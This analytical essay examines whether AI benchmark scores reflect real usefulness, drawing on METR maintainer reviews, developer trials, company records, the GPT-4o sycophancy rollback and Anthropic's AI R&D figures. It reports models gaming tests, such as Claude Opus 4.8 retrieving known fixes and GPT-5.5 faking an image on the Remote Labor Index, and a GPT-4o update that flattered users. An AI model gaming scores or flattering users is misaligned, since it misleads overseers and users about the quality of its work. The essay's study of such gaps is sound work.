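The risk is greatest if people use the same suite to direct the research and to monitor it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect a sudden acceleration in capabilities, which some researchers expect automated AI research to cause. If research agents optimized the index's benchmarks directly, the index could show an acceleration that had not happened.

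A developer can reduce the risk by withholding whole benchmarks from the agents, rather than some questions from each. In the podcast from Epoch AI, Greg Burnham suggests hiding two very different tests, one of routine office work and one of video games, and watching whether models improve on both together. If they did, that would be fairly good evidence of a general gain. He admits that it could still mislead, because a company might have bought training tasks that happen to resemble one of the hidden tests.

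## Do higher scores mean more useful models?

A developer can hide whole benchmarks from its agents to learn whether a gain on one kind of test extends to another. This doesn't show whether the model has become more useful, because people's work may differ from all of the tests in the same ways. Researchers have to compare the model's scores with what happens when people try to use the model's output.

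A score can greatly overstate a model's usefulness and still be a good target, as long as it overstates every version's usefulness by the same proportion. Suppose people can use half of the solutions that pass a test, whichever version wrote them. If a research agent raises the score from 60% to 64%, the share of all solutions that people can use rises from 30% to 32%, and the agent is right to prefer the new version. But if people can use only 46% of the new version's passing solutions, its usable share is 29.4%, and the agent has chosen the worse model.

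### Code that passes the tests but not the review

The closest comparison of scores with usefulness uses SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark whose tests OpenAI later showed to be faulty. In a real open-source project, a solution that passes the benchmark's hidden tests would also have to satisfy a maintainer, who decides which changes to merge into the code.

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 of its problems without being told who or what had written them. The solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an acceptance rate of 34% becomes 50%.

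Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Others broke other code or didn't properly fix the reported fault, so the tests had missed functional errors as well as bad style.

The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually get comments and revise. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The maintainers also reviewed the changes without the automatic checks they normally run. But METR asked them not to require new tests with each change, which made acceptance easier.

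METR also converted both measures into 50% time horizons, measured in human working time.

| Model | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Only the large overall difference between the columns is reliable, because the benchmark's problems cover a narrow range of lengths. Still, GPT-5 did slightly better than Claude Opus 4 on the tests but worse in the maintainers' judgement, and the maintainers objected to its code quality much more often than to the Claude models'. An agent using test scores to choose between two versions that differed in this way would probably choose the wrong one.

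### Developers with and without AI

A randomized trial can measure usefulness more directly, by timing people on work they had already planned to do. In METR's first trial, which collected data from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected to save time. The best models of that period could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, so a model with a respectable score could still slow experts down.

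In August 2025, METR (2026) started a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Neither result is statistically clear, because the confidence interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were often missing from the trial. Some developers refused to do half of their work without AI. In a survey, 30–50% of the developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided, and one said they avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably put others off. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard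 to report how long each task had taken.

All of this probably hides some of the benefit. METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but treats the data as very weak evidence of how much. METR (2026) put it more firmly in a progress report for the same month, describing "material acceleration" from recent models. This agrees in direction with the benchmarks, which rose over the same period. The trial became harder to run as the tools improved, which is awkward because a developer who wants to check a score against real use needs such trials most when the score is rising fast.

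### A company that made output the target

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output as merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged. Anyone can raise that number by splitting one change into three, so the target was a fairly good test of Goodhart's law.

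He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Because some of that rise may have had nothing to do with AI, they compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same month whose use hadn't changed. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. About 12% came when a developer first adopted the tools, and the rest built up with use.

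Developers weren't assigned the tools at random, and busy developers may use AI more. The estimated average effect of adoption ranges from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the lowest estimate isn't clearly different from zero.

He and colleagues looked for signs that the engineers had gamed the target and found few. Output hardly moved when the target was announced, but rose as individual developers took up the tools. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting work into more pull requests would have made it smaller. Features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole, so the extra work wasn't mostly routine maintenance. Additional working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues acknowledge that none of these checks measures what the added code achieved.

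The strain appeared in code review, where the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewers covered 84%, up from about 19%. The company didn't have to undo merged changes more often, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but both measures could easily miss slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain.

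The number of pull requests also doesn't include what they cost. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, so the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories (code collections) created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. He and colleagues suggest that this difference could help explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, whose developers worked on mature projects.

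### From lines of code to software people use

A merged change is only one step toward a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used records of more than 100,000 people on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, to follow the same developers through several stages of production. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

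The table gives the increases for weeks 21 to 30 after developers adopted an interactive coding agent, such as Claude Code. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a numbered version that users can install.

| Output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

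Demirer and colleagues calculate increases of 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases when they add the effects of autocomplete and of agents that work unattended. Most of the data on these tools end in December 2025, before the current generation of models.

Part of the decline down the table may arise because AI agents often write more code than a job needs. This inflates the number of lines and weakens the inference that He and colleagues drew from larger pull requests. But the extra code can't explain why commits rose so much more than releases.

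Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links, meaning stages where people still do work that AI hasn't sped up. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage, U, with human effort at the present one, H. Measuring both relative to their levels before AI, and using the values they fitted to the data, the standard formula becomes

stage output = (0.75 × U⁻³ + 0.25 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

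If U doubles and H stays at 1, the stage produces 43% more. If U grows without limit, the stage still produces only 59% more, because there are too few people to handle what arrives. The gain shrinks further at each stage. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, and applying the formula five times to that increase gives about 9% more releases, compared with the 10% observed. This agreement is limited support for the model, because the two fitted values came from the same figures. Demirer and colleagues also call the model highly stylized.

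They also looked at whether people used the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months stayed flat or fell in Apple's, Google's and Chrome's stores. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

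The new apps may be poor, or people may not have the time to find and try twice as many. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use, which includes much of what engineers at large firms produce. Coding models could therefore have improved even though downloads stayed flat.

### Freelance projects, office tasks and a laboratory

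The most demanding test of this kind outside programming is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Half of the projects took a person more than 11.5 hours, according to Scale Labs, and all 240 together cost $144,000, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

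When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later scores of 4.17% for Opus 4.6, 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Fable 5. The newer models also worked with better agent software, so the models alone don't account for the whole increase. The Decoder gives a provisional figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, from when evaluators had scored only 218 of its projects.

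These rates look low beside most benchmark scores, partly because the index gives no credit for work that is nearly good enough. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave partial credit. They tested models on tasks that their institute, Epoch AI, does regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% of the marks. In a colleague's earlier attempt, the AI failed every task. The two kinds of score are compatible, since a model could meet two-thirds of the requirements in every job without finishing any of them to a client's satisfaction.

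Physical work adds another obstacle. In February 2026, a different Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. About four people (5.2%) succeeded with help from AI models and about five (6.6%) succeeded without it, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for current ones. The trial is still a reasonable warning that correct written advice doesn't give a beginner manual skill or the experience to notice a failing experiment.

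### Four reasons for the gap

The test may check only part of the job. This explains much of what METR's maintainers found, because the hidden tests didn't measure style and missed some functional errors. The score was an incomplete proxy from the start, so it could be misleading without anyone gaming the test. A developer can reduce the problem by grading more of the job, but that costs more.

People and organizations may be the bottleneck. The score can then be accurate and the code good, but the benefit is delayed until someone reviews the code. Demirer and colleagues favour this explanation, and it fits well with the overloaded reviewers in the study by He and colleagues. This bottleneck should rarely mislead an agent about which of two models is better, because it delays the work of both. The exception is a model whose work is easier to check. Where reviewers are scarce, such a model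 could be more useful than one that solves slightly more problems, but a test that only counts solved problems would rank it lower.

The model may lack context. A benchmark problem usually includes everything needed to solve it, but real work can depend on what an employee already knows, such as what the client disliked last time and why the team abandoned the obvious approach. This explanation fits the weak gains in older repositories, although those repositories also used older technology. Missing context may also explain some of the maintainers' complaints, if a model broke a project's conventions because nobody had mentioned them. If missing context is the problem, better instructions or search tools could make a model much more useful without further training.

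A model may also have gamed the score, and only this is proxy gaming in the strict sense. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 often retrieved the known fix. The Decoder reports that in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 faked an image that is normally rendered from a 3D design. Hong and colleagues also mention developers training models specifically to do well on the benchmark.

The comparisons with real work provide little evidence about how common gaming is. METR's maintainers recorded bad code, not cheating, and they would have had trouble detecting cheating by memorization. A model that had memorized the original fix from its training data would produce code very similar to what the project had merged, so it would do well with both the tests and the maintainers.

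Most of the measured gap therefore has explanations that don't involve gaming, which gives some support to the view that capability is a robust target. But an agent rewarded for test scores would neglect readable code just as surely as it would exploit a leaked answer, and METR's review suggests that a solution's usability depends in good part on its readability.

### Does the gap grow as scores rise?

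In METR's review, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. METR calls this only weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1 points, when the sample includes only models that led the field at their release, and the trend was reversed in one of the three projects.

The gap in points between test scores and adjusted acceptance rates would widen as scores rose even if the acceptance rate stayed a constant proportion of the test score. The oldest model passed the tests on about 30 of the 95 problems, or 32%, and the newest on about 63, or 66%. Averaged over all five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was about 57% of the test score. If that proportion had never changed, the gap would have grown from about 14 points to 29 in the 15 months between the two models,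 or roughly 12 points a year. METR observed slightly slower growth. In these data the proportion looks steady, and it could even have risen a little.

Other evidence suggests that usefulness rises with scores. METR's returning developers probably lost time with AI at first but probably saved time later, and the best result on the Remote Labor Index increased sixfold in about eight months. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, Demirer and colleagues found that its effect on commits settled to a lower level while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, then rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5. They think the better model caused the rise, because gradual learning by users would be unlikely to produce a decline followed by a jump.

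He and colleagues could not confirm that. At their company, AI use rose steeply over the same months as the new models arrived, and when they tested a made-up release in August 2025, they measured as large an effect as for the real ones. Practice explains the gain in their data at least as well as the new models do. The evidence from early adopters seems stronger to me on this point, but it measures commits, which are a long way from released software. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between written and released code to narrow if AI takes over more of the later stages. The change from human to automated review at He's company may be an early example, provided the automated reviewers are good enough.

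All these trends compare models released months apart, whereas a research agent chooses between nearly identical versions. The closest pair in METR's review is GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which had almost equal test results, and the maintainers ranked them in the opposite order from the tests. Also, no automated loop had run thousands of trials to raise any of these models' scores. The discount may have been steady partly because human developers cared about code quality even when the benchmark didn't measure it.

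A developer could check by having maintainers review a sample of passing solutions from both versions. This works when the acceptance rates differ widely. But to reliably distinguish a rate of 50% from one of 46%, as in the example at the start, the maintainers would have to review about 2,400 solutions from each version. METR's maintainers reviewed 296 in total from all five models.

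## Can users and revenue correct what benchmarks miss?

METR's maintainers judged a few hundred solutions, while customers of a popular model judge its work millions of times a day. People who consider capability a robust target therefore finally appeal to the market, since customers presumably won't keep paying for a model that only does well on tests. Llama 4's reception fits this account, since users noticed within days that the model fell short of its ranking.

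Customers' reactions can correct research only if they come soon enough and the developer can tell which change caused them. The correction also fails if a model can easily please customers without becoming more useful.

### What customers can show a developer

Total revenue depends on too much besides the model to guide individual research decisions, and long contracts can delay customers' reactions.

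An A/B test can separate the model's effect on cancellations from other causes. The developer randomly assigns each user one of two versions of the model. The groups then differ only by chance and by the version they use, so a difference in cancellations too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the model.

The trouble is that most differences are small. Suppose 5% of subscribers cancel each month, and a slightly worse model would raise this to 5.1%. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula gives

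subscribers per group = 7.84 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 745,000

Here 0.001 is the difference between the two cancellation rates, and 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. The trial would last a month. Karpathy's agent can try a hundred changes in one night, and testing them all this way would require about 75 million subscribers. The developer would also have to build each change into a full-size model first.

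Developers can get faster feedback from users' ratings or from how often people come back in the first few days. But people may initially like a response that doesn't help them, so these quick signals are proxies too.

### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

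OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

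Before release, the updated model's scores on OpenAI's standard evaluations were fine, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the evaluation and A/B test results were favourable.

The A/B test failed because it had the same error as the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then checked the result by the same measure. Retesting on a million more users might well have made the update look better.

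Correction then took only three days because the flattery was absurd enough for people to make fun of it. Someone who receives one flattering answer may enjoy it, but the flattery is easy to notice in a collection of such answers to other people's bad ideas. A version only a little more flattering than its predecessor would probably have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

The case also shows how hard it is to trace a fault, even with complete records. The update combined the new reward with other changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI could say only that the combination may have caused the fault.

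### Faults that users would not report

A programmer finds out quickly when code crashes, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together, or what a contract clause means, may never learn that the answer was wrong. Economists call such services credence goods, because buyers can't judge their quality even after using them.

A hypothetical example shows how user complaints could mislead a developer. An old version of a model makes 4 errors in every 100 answers, and users notice 3. A new version makes 6 errors but explains them so convincingly that users notice only 1. If users report every error they notice, complaints fall by two-thirds while errors rise by half. An agent that selected the version with fewer complaints would therefore choose the less accurate one.

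Some other faults are equally hard for users to see:

- A security hole in working code may cause no trouble until an attacker finds it.
- A person who gets an adequate plan doesn't know that the previous version would have suggested a much better one.
- If a model loses an ability that one user in 10,000 needs, the effect on cancellations is far too small to detect.
- People who receive a model's spam or fake reviews suffer from them, but the customer who ordered them is satisfied.

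Experts can find many of these faults by examining a sample of the model's work, as METR's maintainers did. The market doesn't supply this test automatically, so someone must pay for it separately.

### Reed's case against the sealed laboratory

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) puts much more trust in customers. He argues that a company that automated its AI research and cut it off from the economy would improve little except its test scores. Many forecasters instead expect that once AI systems can do AI research, superhuman skill in every other field will follow within a year or so.

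Reed claims that models become good at what they practise. If they were gaining a single general ability, their skills should be fairly even, but models that outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam still lost at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds reinforcement learning environments. The company says each environment takes one engineer about a week and repairs one observed failure in a leading model.

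Reed then argues that most kinds of work have left no examples for a model to practise on. Programmers have published huge amounts of code, and the code is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Claude, for example, writes well about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He argues that learning more from each example wouldn't help, because many tasks have no examples.

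A company might try to simulate the missing practice, but Reed gives two reasons to doubt that this would work. One is that a simulation needs a way to score success, and researchers without access to the real task can't check whether the score is right. As evidence, he cites the passing SWE-bench solutions that METR's maintainers rejected.

His other reason, which he considers more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Which of two products people will prefer depends on what millions of people know and want, and that information exists only once they choose, so no simulator could predict it, however good it was.

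Reed argues that designers would need a varied set of real problems even for a system that learned quickly on the job. The system might not need to practise beforehand, but its designers would still have to find out which learning method was best. He concludes that models will gain skill outside coding mostly by being used across the economy, where customers supply the problems and judge the results. A company could instead recreate parts of the economy, perhaps by building factories and recording the workers, but he expects this to be slow and expensive.

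### Would skill spread further than Reed expects?

Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess, and his evidence from SWE-bench is weaker than he suggests. He takes it to show that scores can rise without more of the code becoming acceptable, but in METR's review the maintainers accepted a growing share of the models' work as scores rose.

His first step is also open to dispute. A commenter on the essay points to grokking, in which a neural network that has apparently only memorized its training examples suddenly does well on new ones after much more training. If something similar happened across whole fields of work, practice in a few of them might be enough. This is speculative, since grokking is best known from small networks trained on simple problems.

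Before Reed's essay appeared, a commenter on the newsletter Interconnects argued that many current abilities already come from "reasonably far generalization". The rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects offers some support for this claim. But developers may have bought or built training tasks that resemble those projects, which would fit Reed's account equally well. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing which tasks the models were trained on.

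Better data efficiency would also matter more than Reed allows. A method can learn nothing from zero examples, as he says, but few useful tasks would lack examples for long. If a system could learn a job from 20 attempts instead of 20 million, a short trial with one customer might provide enough data. Developers could compare learning methods on fields where they already have good records, hiding each field in turn and testing how quickly the system learns it. None of this would answer the argument from Hayek, because nobody can learn customers' preferences before the customers have formed them.

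The commenter who raised grokking also expects developers to start with industries where deployment is easy, perhaps business software, and to learn from managers' feedback there. That seems likely, and Reed could accept it, since learning this way is a form of deployment. They would then disagree about how much contact with customers a laboratory needs. Today's leading companies sell their models and can learn from how people use them, so they are not sealed off in the way Reed's argument assumes.

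### The laboratory as its own customer

Reed makes an exception for coding, and for some marketing, communications and legal work, because Anthropic "clearly benefits from being its own customer". The same is true of AI research, because the people who train a model can use it to build the next one and find out early whether it is good at the work. They have records of what it did, understand the task, and lose time if it fails, a combination that no outside customer offers.

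Anthropic described its experience in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, and in September it published an index of how much of its research Claude does. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The figures in these publications differ widely.

| Measure | Result | Basis |
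|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Count of lines |
| Researchers' output, March 2026 | About 4 times the level without AI | Median estimate of 130 employees |
| Employees' productivity, October 2026 | About 12 times the level without AI | Informal polls and interviews |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks, May 2026 | 76%, up 50 points in six months | Verdicts by a Claude model |
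| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads, August 2026 | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Ratings by Claude models |
| Pace of progress on benchmarks since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier pace | METR's analysis of an index of test scores |

Lines of code and the share of work that Claude leads measure activity, so they could rise even if the work made the next model no better. Anthropic says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not reach full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured.

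The September index also relies on Claude models to assess Claude's work. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic assembled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how employees and AI had carried them out, and separate Claude models then rated the level of automation. A rater that shares the blind spots of the model it is rating may overlook the same failures. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work done by AI.

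Employees' estimates have a different weakness, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's first trial, experienced developers expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the figure of 12 comes from people using Anthropic's most capable internal model, and that it is twice what employees reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence.

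Even if the employees were right, weak links like those Demirer and colleagues describe would hold the company back. Anthropic cites a similar principle, Amdahl's law, when it describes human code review as a new bottleneck. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the remaining 45% unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.0

A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be true, but the 55% figure was chosen only to make them agree.

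The most persuasive case in Anthropic's June account is from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's service by a factor of a thousand. The errors were failures that Anthropic wanted to fix, not a test someone had set up, so the result is useful whatever Claude scores on a benchmark. However, Anthropic presumably chose the case because it went well, and the claim that a person would have needed four years to do the same work is one engineer's estimate.

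In another case, agents spent 800 hours on the AI safety problem of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. They recovered 97% of the performance lost to the weak supervision, compared with 23% for two researchers working for about a week. But the method did not transfer cleanly to the models Anthropic uses. Unlike a researcher who only wants a good score, a company that needs the result for its own models has a reason to look for that kind of failure.

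Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models to suggest a next step based only on what had happened before. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Claude appears to be getting better at avoiding people's mistakes, but it was still much worse than researchers at their best.

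### Twice the pace, on benchmarks

METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

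If that is right, most of the work Anthropic's researchers and agents did together in 2026 can't have been wasted on false gains. But the 1.9 in the table comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has the same weakness as the original if researchers target its benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

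The result also varies with the analysis. Lorica gives 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of treating the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the data include other companies' models.

Customers have had no chance to test part of this acceleration. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic's own estimate was at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. Employees had used at least one of these models, but customers had not, so complaints and sales could not show whether the newest scores were inflated.

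METR also saw other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative before publication, so outsiders can't judge whether it would answer these doubts. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the redacted details could help other companies go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

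None of this contradicts Reed. He expects a laboratory to improve quickly at coding, where it can use its own models, and he would predict fast progress on the kind of tasks in METR's estimate. A better test of his view would be whether models also improved twice as fast at work that AI companies don't do themselves.

### What revenue growth can show

Customers lose money if they are wrong about a model, so their spending is stronger evidence than a rating or a survey answer. OpenAI's chief financial officer said its annualized revenue rose from about $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

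Part of this growth has little to do with better models. A company's revenue is

revenue = number of customers × use per customer × price per unit of use

If a distribution deal doubles the number of customers and the company raises prices by half, revenue triples with the same model. Use per customer is also ambiguous. Developers often charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, and an agent on a long task processes far more than a chatbot. Customers may be paying for work that models couldn't do before, or for a model that uses more words to do the same job.

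One company's growth may also be weak evidence about the whole field. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd attributes the apparent acceleration in AI companies' revenue to Anthropic, and thinks its growth might slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

A company can also take customers from a rival without having a much better model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's best model 1,503 points on the Arena in March 2026 and OpenAI's 1,481. A model with a 22-point lead should win only about 53% of the votes between the two. According to the report, companies now compete more on cost, reliability and performance in particular fields. These benefit customers, but low cost and wide distribution are not model capabilities.

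Spending can also grow much faster than results, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied. Anyone who used Anthropic's income from this customer to measure the model's improvement would have overestimated it many times over, although something had improved.

Revenue is therefore better evidence about whether models improved than about how much. Two years of growth on this scale would be hard to explain if developers had raised only test scores, especially in coding, where customers run the code that models write and can switch to a competitor fairly easily. The evidence is weaker for medical or legal advice, where a confident wrong answer may sell as well as a right one.
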